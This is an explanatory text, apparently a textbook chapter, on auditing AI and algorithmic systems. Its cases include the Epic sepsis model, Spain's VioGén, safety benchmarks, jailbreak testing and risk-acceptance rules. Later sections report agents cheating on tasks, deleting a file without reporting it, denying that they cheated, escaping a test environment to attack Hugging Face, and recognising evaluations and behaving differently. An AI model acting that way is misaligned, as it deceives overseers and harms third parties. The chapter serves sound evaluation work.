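Finding that many cases can take a lot of work. Only 1% of the chatbot's conversations involve an emergency, so an auditor who sampled at random would have to review about 30,000 to find 300. Oakden-Rayner notes that breast screening detects cancer in 0.3% to 0.7% of women, so finding 300 cancers would take about 43,000 to 100,000 screenings.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those in real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten heart attack cases provide much less evidence than cases from 300 different patients. If the company corrects the chatbot's mistakes and then repeats the test on the same cases, a result with no errors mainly shows that it fixed those cases.

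### One sepsis model at several hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Several studies, including a 2021 external validation by Wong, Otles and colleagues, found that the model was poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Its AUC in such studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

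One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alarm at that point adds little.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits, including 7,401 that involved sepsis, at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version triggered the alarms while the old one ran silently on the same patients, so the researchers could compare them directly. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

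The sites still differed considerably:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that caught 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's cut-off score. On a scale of 0 to 100, the alarm at Michigan had to sound at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer there. AUC does not reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of patients' scores. If every score at a new hospital were ten points lower, the AUC would be the same but a fixed cut-off would miss more patients. For the same reason, the hip-fracture model's AUC of 0.980 in external validation does not guarantee that its original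 cut-off would catch as many fractures there.

The excluded cases also matter. During a patient's first hour, the model is unreliable without the result of a standard blood test. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave advance warning of about 42% of all cases. An auditor concerned with harm should report both the 60% and the 42% figures, because a missing blood test result doesn't make a patient who gets no warning any safer.

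Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group for which the model did disproportionately badly. The kind of sepsis may matter more. The model did better at sites where more cases began in the emergency department, and the researchers suspect it is worse at predicting sepsis that develops later, during a hospital stay, but they did not measure its performance on the two kinds separately. An audit limited to demographic groups could miss such a weakness.

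False alarms were so common that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, but that doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate, and busy staff may start to ignore alerts.

Which patients had sepsis was open to dispute. The researchers used their version of a standard definition, which counts only patients for whom someone ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked would not appear as a miss. Epic had also trained the new version of its model to predict cases under the same standard definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which may make the results look better than they would under another one. The study did not measure whether the alarms saved lives.

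By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one despite its years of poor published results.

### VioGén and the danger of a low score

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police judge which women face further violence from a partner or former partner. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous error, because women with low scores receive less protection. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in 2022, seven weeks before her husband killed her. The article also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall, so one death is not enough to determine whether it does more good than harm.

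Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how the system worked at the time. When a woman reported violence, police recorded which of 35 risk indicators were present. The software added up the answers, weighting some more heavily, and assigned one of five risk levels from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and in 95% of cases they left it unchanged. The system's designers had chosen the cut-offs between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. In 2021, 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels.

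Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered the ministry a free and confidential audit, but the ministry never accepted the offer or gave Eticas the data behind the system. Eticas therefore used public court records of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that used VioGén. It found 126 who had previously reported violence to the police. Of these, 71 had no protection order, and Eticas counted them as false negatives. It divided the other 55, who had an order, by 126 to calculate a sensitivity of 44%.

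That figure is weak evidence of how well the algorithm performs. Judges decide on protection orders, as Eticas acknowledged, and the court records did not contain VioGén's scores. The sample also leaves out every woman whom protection saved. If the system identifies 80 of 100 women in mortal danger and protection saves 60 of those 80, then 20 women die despite protection and the 20 whom the system missed die without it. An auditor who saw only the deaths would calculate a sensitivity of 50%, although the true figure is 80%.

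Eticas also reported that women without children were less likely to receive protection orders. Among the women killed, six of the 21 without children had received one, compared with 48 of the 100 with children. Eticas describes the difference as 44%, but it is about 19 percentage points. Because only 21 of the women had no children, the underlying rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52%, so chance could explain the gap. The gap is weak evidence of bias, though it is a good reason to check the ministry's full records.

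VioGén's developers reported that the part of the system that predicts homicide had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 60%. In the first half of 2021, Spanish police received about 70,000 reports of partner violence, and 21 women died. A tool with 60% specificity would wrongly flag 40% of the other cases, raising about 28,000 false alarms.

The ministry has since replaced the version that Eticas examined. VioGén 2 came into use in October 2024, and new operating rules took effect in July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk and that police must enter more information. Eticas had criticised the no-risk category, but officials called the changes part of a long-planned update, so the audit's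 influence is uncertain.

The dispute continued in October 2026, when Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The share was almost the same in 2021. Whether the scores are too low depends on how many women with lower ratings suffer further attacks, so a low share of high ratings doesn't prove that they are.

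In December the interior minister announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Some of the women and lawyers Eticas interviewed had complained that VioGén undervalued psychological abuse and newer forms such as stalking on social media. Borraz (2026) explains in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry developed the new risk factors after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have to introduce them.

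### Testing with and without access

The sepsis researchers could measure errors without needing Epic's source code because they had the model's scores, the time of each score and the patients' medical records. With these they could count misses and false alarms, compare two versions and find how many patients had no reliable score before they fell ill.

Eticas got VioGén's questions and the cut-offs of an earlier version from published research, but it had no scores for individual women. It therefore knew a good deal about how the system calculated risk but could not measure how often the results were wrong.

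Working from outside did lead Eticas to problems that the scores alone would not have revealed. It interviewed 31 women who had been through the process, and more than 80% described difficulties with the questionnaire. Many women answer it shortly after an assault, and one interviewee had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. The women came from a survivors' network, so the percentage may not hold for everyone, but an auditor who treated the recorded answers as accurate would have missed the problem. Eticas also found that 73% of the women killed had never reported their partner, so VioGén had never assessed them. For the chatbot, the equivalent group would be people with emergencies who give up before they finish describing their symptoms.

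Even with full access, auditors would have difficulty testing these systems, because a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If police protection prevents an attack, a correct high score looks like a false alarm. Researchers can't ethically withhold protection from some women to see what happens. A sepsis alarm, by contrast, can look correct because it prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that help to define a case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

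To measure VioGén's errors, an outside auditor would need anonymous records of each woman's score, any change an officer made to it, the protection she received and any later attack. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose the system's technical incidents. But records of software faults cannot show how often a working system rated a woman's risk too low.

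## Testing chatbots and AI agents

An audit that treats the symptom chatbot as a classifier ignores most of the text that users see. It would count a reply as a success if it discussed indigestion for four paragraphs and recommended an ambulance only in the last line, which a frightened user might never reach.

Users can type anything, so no list of test inputs is complete. Many different replies to one message can be acceptable, so the auditor can't check each reply against a single correct answer. Whether a reply is harmful also depends on who is asking and what they have already said. "Rest and drink plenty of water" is sensible advice for a young adult with a cold, but it could be dangerous for someone who mentioned heart failure six messages earlier.

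Auditors use five main methods to deal with these difficulties:

| Method | What goes in | Who or what usually grades | How auditors check the grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard benchmark | A fixed set of requests, sorted by type of harm | AI models applying a written standard | They compare a sample with human grades |
| Adversarial test | Requests altered to get past a model's safeguards | AI models or people | They compare a sample with human grades |
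| Simulated conversation | The profile of an invented user, whom a person or an AI model plays | Clinicians or other specialists, sometimes AI models | They measure how often specialists agree |
| Dangerous-capability test | A hard task in a closed computer environment | Software that records whether the model completed the task | They look for cheating and technical faults |
| Observation of an agent | Ordinary work that offers a chance to cheat | Software, AI models or people reading a record of the agent's actions | They plant detectable shortcuts or have people review the records |

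### Benchmarks sorted by hazard

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, privacy, self-harm, and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine. MLCommons has more than 24,000 test requests per language. It publishes half for practice and keeps the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the official requests. Each test is one request and one reply.

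*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how graders score replies from 0 to 2 on two scales in the current version, 1.4. *Legitimization* is the degree to which a reply treats harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* is the degree to which it helps someone carry that behaviour out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation, so a reply that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it fails.

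The final grade is mostly relative, so a buyer needs to see the percentage of violating replies as well as the grade. "Very Good" means that a system gave fewer than half as many violating replies as a reference system. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is 0.1% violating replies. If the reference system gave violating replies to 2% of requests, a system that gave them to 0.9% would earn "Very Good" with 108 violations in 12,000 requests.

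AILuminate has a weaker rule for medical advice than for its other categories. A system may answer a medical question in full if it adds that it is not a professional and may make mistakes. The symptom chatbot could therefore tell a man having a heart attack to wait and still pass if it included the disclaimer. A good AILuminate grade is evidence that a chatbot rarely produces hateful or criminal material, but the auditor would need medical test cases to find out whether it recognises emergencies.

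### When the grader is wrong

People can't read tens of thousands of replies for every new model, so AI models do most of the grading. To check their AI graders, Maple and colleagues collected 859 replies that people had labelled. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of them. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, where 1 is perfect agreement, but lower on the separate scales for legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). One person labelled the other 819, so the labels used to check the graders reflect any habits of that reviewer. The AI graders tended to mark safe replies as unsafe.

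Even a small tendency of this kind can swamp the result when unsafe replies are rare. If *p* is the true share of unsafe replies, *s* the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe replies it wrongly flags, then:

**Reported rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f***

Suppose 2% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe, and the grader flags 95% of the unsafe replies and 5% of the safe ones. It will flag 6.8% of all replies, more than three times the true unsafe rate. An auditor who knows the share of unsafe replies the grader flags (*s*) and the share of safe replies it flags (*f*) can calculate the true rate as *p* = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). However, a small error in *f* can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor believed *f* was 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.9%. The auditor therefore needs many human-labelled examples of safe replies to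 measure *f* accurately, as well as examples of unsafe ones.

### Why one try is a poor test

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions cover 136 tasks, each in four slightly different versions, and the researchers put every question to 18 models six times.

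The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions in a family four times. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

For one question, if a model is right on *c* of *n* tries, the chance that *k* of those tries, picked at random, are all right is:

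**C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)**

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33%, when four tries must all be right. The family's score is the product of the results for its four versions.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their failures were concentrated in particular questions. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

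An auditor who tests the symptom chatbot once on each of 1,000 different emergencies would get a fair estimate of its average miss rate, but wouldn't learn which cases are unreliable. If the chatbot mishandles a certain description of a heart attack one time in six, the auditor has an 83% chance of missing the problem in a single try and would need 17 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Repetition also helps the developers, because a case that always fails may point to a missing instruction, while one that fails occasionally may need a safeguard that doesn't depend on how the model words its answer.

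The percentages don't transfer to medical advice, because mistakes about pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. One AI model graded the answers. Another, from a different company, reviewed only the failures and judged about 3% of them to be possibly right. For safety, passing a bad answer is more dangerous than failing a good one, so an auditor should also review a sample of the passes.

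### Testing under attack

A *jailbreak* is a request crafted to get around a model's safeguards. To measure the effect of jailbreaks, Maple and colleagues gave eight openly available models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, first as written and then in altered forms based on known types of attack. The same graders judged both sets of replies. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of about 7.6 percentage points that they call the *resilience gap*.

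Neither percentage measures how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because people chose the requests partly because they were easy to alter. The comparison between models is more useful, though still tentative. Three small models had an average gap of about 21 points, but the researchers used one of them while designing the attacks, which may have exaggerated its weakness.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have resisted the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or given replies that confused the graders. They may also have refused any request that looked like an attack. A model that did this would probably refuse harmless requests written in the same style, so a safety score should be reported with a measure of usefulness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a more uniform pattern in AILuminate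 results. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in normal conditions, but every model tested did worse under attack.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as developers train models to resist it, so some testers recruit people to invent new ones. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions with cash prizes for this purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them succeeded even once. Some probably gave up early, but the figures also suggest that success depends heavily on skill and persistence. A low success rate per attempt therefore gives little assurance of safety if a determined attacker can keep trying.

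### Conversations with vulnerable users

Most of the symptom chatbot's users are not attacking it, so the auditor also has to find out how it responds to users who are frightened, confused or suicidal and who may not say so at the start.

In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues tested how three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, responded to questions about suicide. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 invented questions into five levels of risk. The researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered directly or did something else, such as decline or suggest a helpline. None of the chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the three levels in between.

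The 100 repetitions make the result at the highest level more convincing than a single try would. But whether a chatbot answers or refuses doesn't by itself determine whether its response is safe. Someone who asks how to help a suicidal friend needs an answer, and someone who finally admits to suicidal thoughts may feel dismissed if given only a telephone number. The study also used single questions, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot would detect a risk that emerged gradually. Developers have since replaced the models it tested.

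Whoever grades a chatbot's replies has to know what to look for. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a project in which psychiatry specialists graded replies about self-harm, because ordinary graders might miss what was wrong with them. The specialists first judged how strongly the user's message showed a tendency to self-harm, then graded the reply with that in mind. The same factual paragraph might be acceptable for a student writing an essay but not for a person in crisis.

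Simulated conversations can test how a chatbot handles risks that emerge gradually over several messages. The auditor writes a profile of a user, and a person or an AI model plays that user. For example, the user might ask a symptom chatbot about insomnia and mention in the fifth message that she no longer wants to live. Specialists would then read the whole conversation and judge whether the chatbot noticed, asked if she was in immediate danger and directed her to urgent help. If two specialists often disagree about the same conversations, either the criteria are too vague or the cases are borderline, and the auditor should report how often they disagreed.

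AI models can simulate patients cheaply but imperfectly. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with human survey respondents on 11 tests and found that different models failed in different ways. In one comparison, a model repeated its own answers 22 percentage points more often than people did. Answering a survey differs from describing chest pain, but a simulated patient who never contradicts herself would make the test too easy for the chatbot. An auditor can reduce this problem by having clinicians compare the simulated conversations with real ones that patients have agreed to share.

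### Tests of dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do without its safeguards, whereas the methods so far measure how it behaves with them on. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with no planted weakness and tested whether models could find a way in by themselves. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the results don't describe the versions the public uses, because the institute switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.

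OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By the same calculation that gives the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. That uncertainty hardly matters here, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. One success in many tries is enough to show a dangerous capability, but safe behaviour requires a model to do the right thing every time.

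Tests of agents are easier to grade than conversations because software can record whether the model reached its goal. But a model can pass by finding the answer online, without showing the ability the test was meant to measure. If a model fails because of a technical fault, the result may understate its ability. These tests belong in an audit of the language model, so the small company behind the symptom chatbot would only need to read the results.

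### Watching agents at work

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. Suppose the symptom chatbot can book appointments, and the company tells it to get every urgent patient a slot within a day. It could meet the target by recording bookings that the clinic never confirmed. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose.

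Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

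The models differed enormously:

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table could be due to chance, but the difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large for that. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Buyers should therefore check the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

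Detecting when an AI agent cheats on a test is difficult, and asking the agent doesn't work well. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. Reading the record of what the agent did works better but takes much longer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 such records, covering 22 models, 23 tasks and three sets of instructions. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Stern instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

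NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses an AI tool to search these records for cheating and has people check every case it flags. This removes false accusations, but NIST acknowledges that it doesn't catch the cases the tool misses. To estimate how many there are, people would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged records. Finding no cheating in 300 of them would suggest that fewer than 1% of unflagged records contain it.

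*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Grading is reliable for these planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

Testing an AI agent can itself cause harm. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark left their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who tests the booking chatbot should therefore connect it to a copy of the clinic's calendar, not the real one.

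### Whether a score predicts harm

A test is *valid* for a safety audit if models with better scores do less harm in use. The most direct way to check this would be to compare several models' scores with injury rates among their users, but few companies learn what happens to users after a conversation.

User reports offer a partial check. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 41% as negligible and 3.4% (121 cases) as severe. Only 6% involved reward hacking, while 17% involved destructive actions and 43% involved agents that did more than anyone had asked. Nobody verified the complaints, and users notice a deleted file more readily than a faked result. The collection also doesn't count the times agents worked properly, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. It does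 suggest that an agent with a low cheating score could still cause other kinds of trouble.

Tests also cover only some of the languages users speak. Most multilingual safety benchmarks include 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

Models can sometimes recognise a test, which also threatens its validity. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. According to the Office of the Chair, the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that some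 models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Test cases are often tidier than real messages, and a model may have learned to be more careful with text that looks like an exam, without any plan to deceive. The effect on an audit is the same whether or not deception is involved. Suppose the symptom chatbot recognises 80% of the test cases as tests and misses 0.5% of the emergencies among them, but misses 3% of the emergencies it takes for real. The auditor would measure a miss rate of 1.0%, which just meets the 99% criterion. Among the 1,000 people with real emergencies each month, the chatbot would miss 30 instead of the expected ten.

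Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by building the cases from real conversations, spelling mistakes included. They can also have doctors review a random sample of conversations from after release and compare the miss rate with the test's. That sample would have to be large, and the company would have to contact some patients to learn whether the advice was right.

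## Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable

Tests give the auditor an estimate of how often a system fails, and somebody then has to decide whether that is too often. Suppose 1,000 people with emergencies use the symptom chatbot each month, and an early version missed 5% of them, or 50 people. The company added a fixed set of questions about warning signs, and the miss rate fell to 1%, so the chatbot now wrongly tells ten people a month to wait. Whether ten is acceptable depends on the rule the auditor applies, and the common rules lead to different answers.

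### Why the limit can't be zero

Non-maleficence forbids only unjustified harm and risk, so some remaining risk can be acceptable. A limit of zero risk would itself cause harm, because the company could meet it only by sending every user to hospital or closing the service. Sending every user to hospital would add about 94,000 needless visits a month to the present 4,950, and the longer queues would endanger other patients. If the service closed, one in five people with an emergency would again stay home.

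Nobody could verify a risk limit of zero, because no test is large enough to rule out a very small miss rate. An auditor can still stop the release if testing finds a failure that must never occur, but this rule doesn't guarantee that the risk is zero.

### Four rules applied to the same ten people

The simplest rule is a *fixed limit*. Under the 99% criterion, a system with 50 misses fails and one with ten just passes. If the limit were one in 1,000, the system with ten would fail too. A fixed limit is easy to check and hard to dispute afterwards, but someone has to justify the number.

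They also have to choose whether to limit the rate of missed emergencies or the total number. If use of the chatbot tripled, a 1% miss rate would mean 30 missed emergencies a month. A health ministry that had promised to suspend the service after 20 would have to do so, even though each user's risk had not changed. The rate matters more to a person deciding whether to use the chatbot, but whoever is responsible for the whole population has more reason to care about the total.

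Another rule is *comparison with the human or system replaced*. Without any service, 200 of the 1,000 people would stay home, so the later version's ten misses and the early version's 50 both look very good. If the early version's mistakes were spread evenly, it left 190 people better off than they would have been with no service and 40 worse off. An auditor who compared the chatbot only with no service would have approved it before the company added the warning-sign questions. Both versions fail when compared with a nurse who misses one emergency in 200, or five a month.

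Under the third rule, the company must reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), a standard from British workplace safety law. The company must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the company must still add a safeguard that costs slightly more than it saves.

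Suppose the company could hire nurses to phone users who gave ambiguous answers and whom the chatbot had told to wait. This would reduce monthly misses from ten to four and cost $60,000 a month, or $10,000 for each missed emergency prevented. If one missed emergency in ten ends in death, that is $100,000 for each death prevented. American government agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the company would have to hire the nurses, and ten misses a month would be unacceptable until it did. If the nurses cost $60 million a month, preventing a death would cost $100 million, and the company could reasonably refuse to hire them.

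An auditor who uses ALARP alone has no upper limit on acceptable risk. If no affordable safeguard existed, even 50 misses would be as low as reasonably practicable. British regulators therefore combine ALARP with a limit that applies regardless of cost.

The fourth is a *precautionary rule*, under which the company must take precautions against serious and irreversible harm even when the evidence of danger is incomplete. Heart muscle that dies during a heart attack doesn't grow back, so the rule applies to the chatbot. If the 1% figure comes from ten misses in a test of 1,000 emergencies, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.7%. A cautious auditor would therefore ask whether 17 missed emergencies a month were acceptable, and might allow only a limited release, with nurses checking the advice, until there was more evidence.

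A stricter version would forbid any activity that might cause irreversible harm. It gives no guidance here, because withholding the chatbot could also lead to irreversible harm for people who would stay home without it.

| Rule | 50 misses a month | Ten misses a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1% | Unacceptable | Just acceptable |
| Better than no service (200 misses) | Acceptable | Acceptable |
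| At least as good as the nurse (five misses) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Unacceptable, since the warning-sign questions were affordable | Unacceptable if the nurses cost $60,000, acceptable if they cost $60 million |
| Precaution | Unacceptable | Limited release until a larger test |

The rules give different answers because they measure different things. A fixed limit depends only on the chatbot, comparison on what else users could have, ALARP on what else the company could do, and precaution on how much anyone knows. An auditor can therefore use them together. The fixed limit works best as a maximum, and the other rules can require the company to reduce the risk further. Ten misses a month would then be hard to justify if users could phone the nurse, but could be acceptable if they had no other advice and the company had no affordable way to reduce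 the misses.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations make this judgement with a *risk matrix*, a grid in which one side shows likelihood and the other severity. Each cell has a colour: green for acceptable, yellow for risks that need attention and red for unacceptable. For the chatbot, the grid might look like this:

| Chance of happening in a month | Fewer than 10 missed emergencies | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
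|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 10% to 50% | Green | Red | Red |
| Below 10% | Green | Yellow | Red |

A matrix is quick to read and gives doctors, engineers and managers something to discuss together. It is much less reliable as a way of deciding, for several reasons:

- *Wide cells hide large differences.* The red cell in the centre includes a 10% chance of ten missed emergencies and a 50% chance of 99. The expected numbers are one and about 50.
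- *The colours can reverse the order of two risks.* A 12% chance that an outage causes ten misses is red, although the expected number is only 1.2. A 9% chance that a faulty update causes 90 misses is yellow, although the expected number is 8.1.
- *Splitting a risk makes it look smaller.* The chatbot's ten misses a month are red. If the company lists them as four heart attacks, three strokes and three other emergencies, it gets three yellow entries and no red one.
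- *Words mean different things to different people.* If the rows said "likely" and "unlikely" instead of giving percentages, two assessors could agree completely about the evidence and still choose different rows.

The colours in a risk matrix, like the multiplied scores in an FMEA table, can hide a moral choice. Whoever drew the grid decided that a 9% chance of 90 missed emergencies needed only attention, and people who fill it in later may never ask why. A matrix also leaves out the chatbot's benefits and the alternatives open to its users. An auditor who has the numbers should report them beside the colour and add up related risks before choosing a cell.

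### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" systems to judge whether risk is acceptable. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Because the system is also judged as a whole, a company that divided its missed emergencies into three small entries would still have to justify the total.

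Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for risks they can't eliminate, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training for the organisations that use the system. The chatbot company could not rely on a warning alone if it was technically feasible to add the missing questions about arm and jaw pain.

Providers must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, so they can't adjust the thresholds to fit the results. But Article 9 doesn't set any thresholds or specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and a regulator or court may review the decision later. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it probably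 doesn't cover a shortage of ambulances.

Lawyers disagree about whether cost may be considered when judging if a risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and supported amendments that would add reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations. The Act's final text limits the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" risks, but its paragraph on acceptability has no explicit reasonableness test.

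Some scholars now read "acceptable" to mean that a provider may stop adding safeguards once the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Others object that the Act regulates risks and contains little about benefits, unlike EU law on medical devices, which explicitly requires weighing risk against benefit to patients. The first reading is easier to apply, since a provider has to stop adding safeguards at some point. But the words "technically feasible" are a poor basis for rejecting a design change merely because it is expensive.

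Article 9 does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The chatbot could fall into either category, because Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage and some medical software counts as a medical device.

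EU lawmakers postponed the rules in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight among the reasons. Even once published, the standards may not determine how much risk is acceptable for the chatbot, because general standards rarely set a limit for one particular use.

### Risk tiers for the most capable models

The company that supplies the chatbot's language model may have separate duties. The AI Act has specific rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's part on catastrophic risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting and assumed that the chapter would apply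 to only about five to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the code agree to set *risk tiers*, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. A tier might begin when a model could help an untrained person make a known biological weapon. Developers use capabilities because nobody can measure how often a model causes a catastrophe the way an auditor can count missed emergencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance which further capabilities would concern it.

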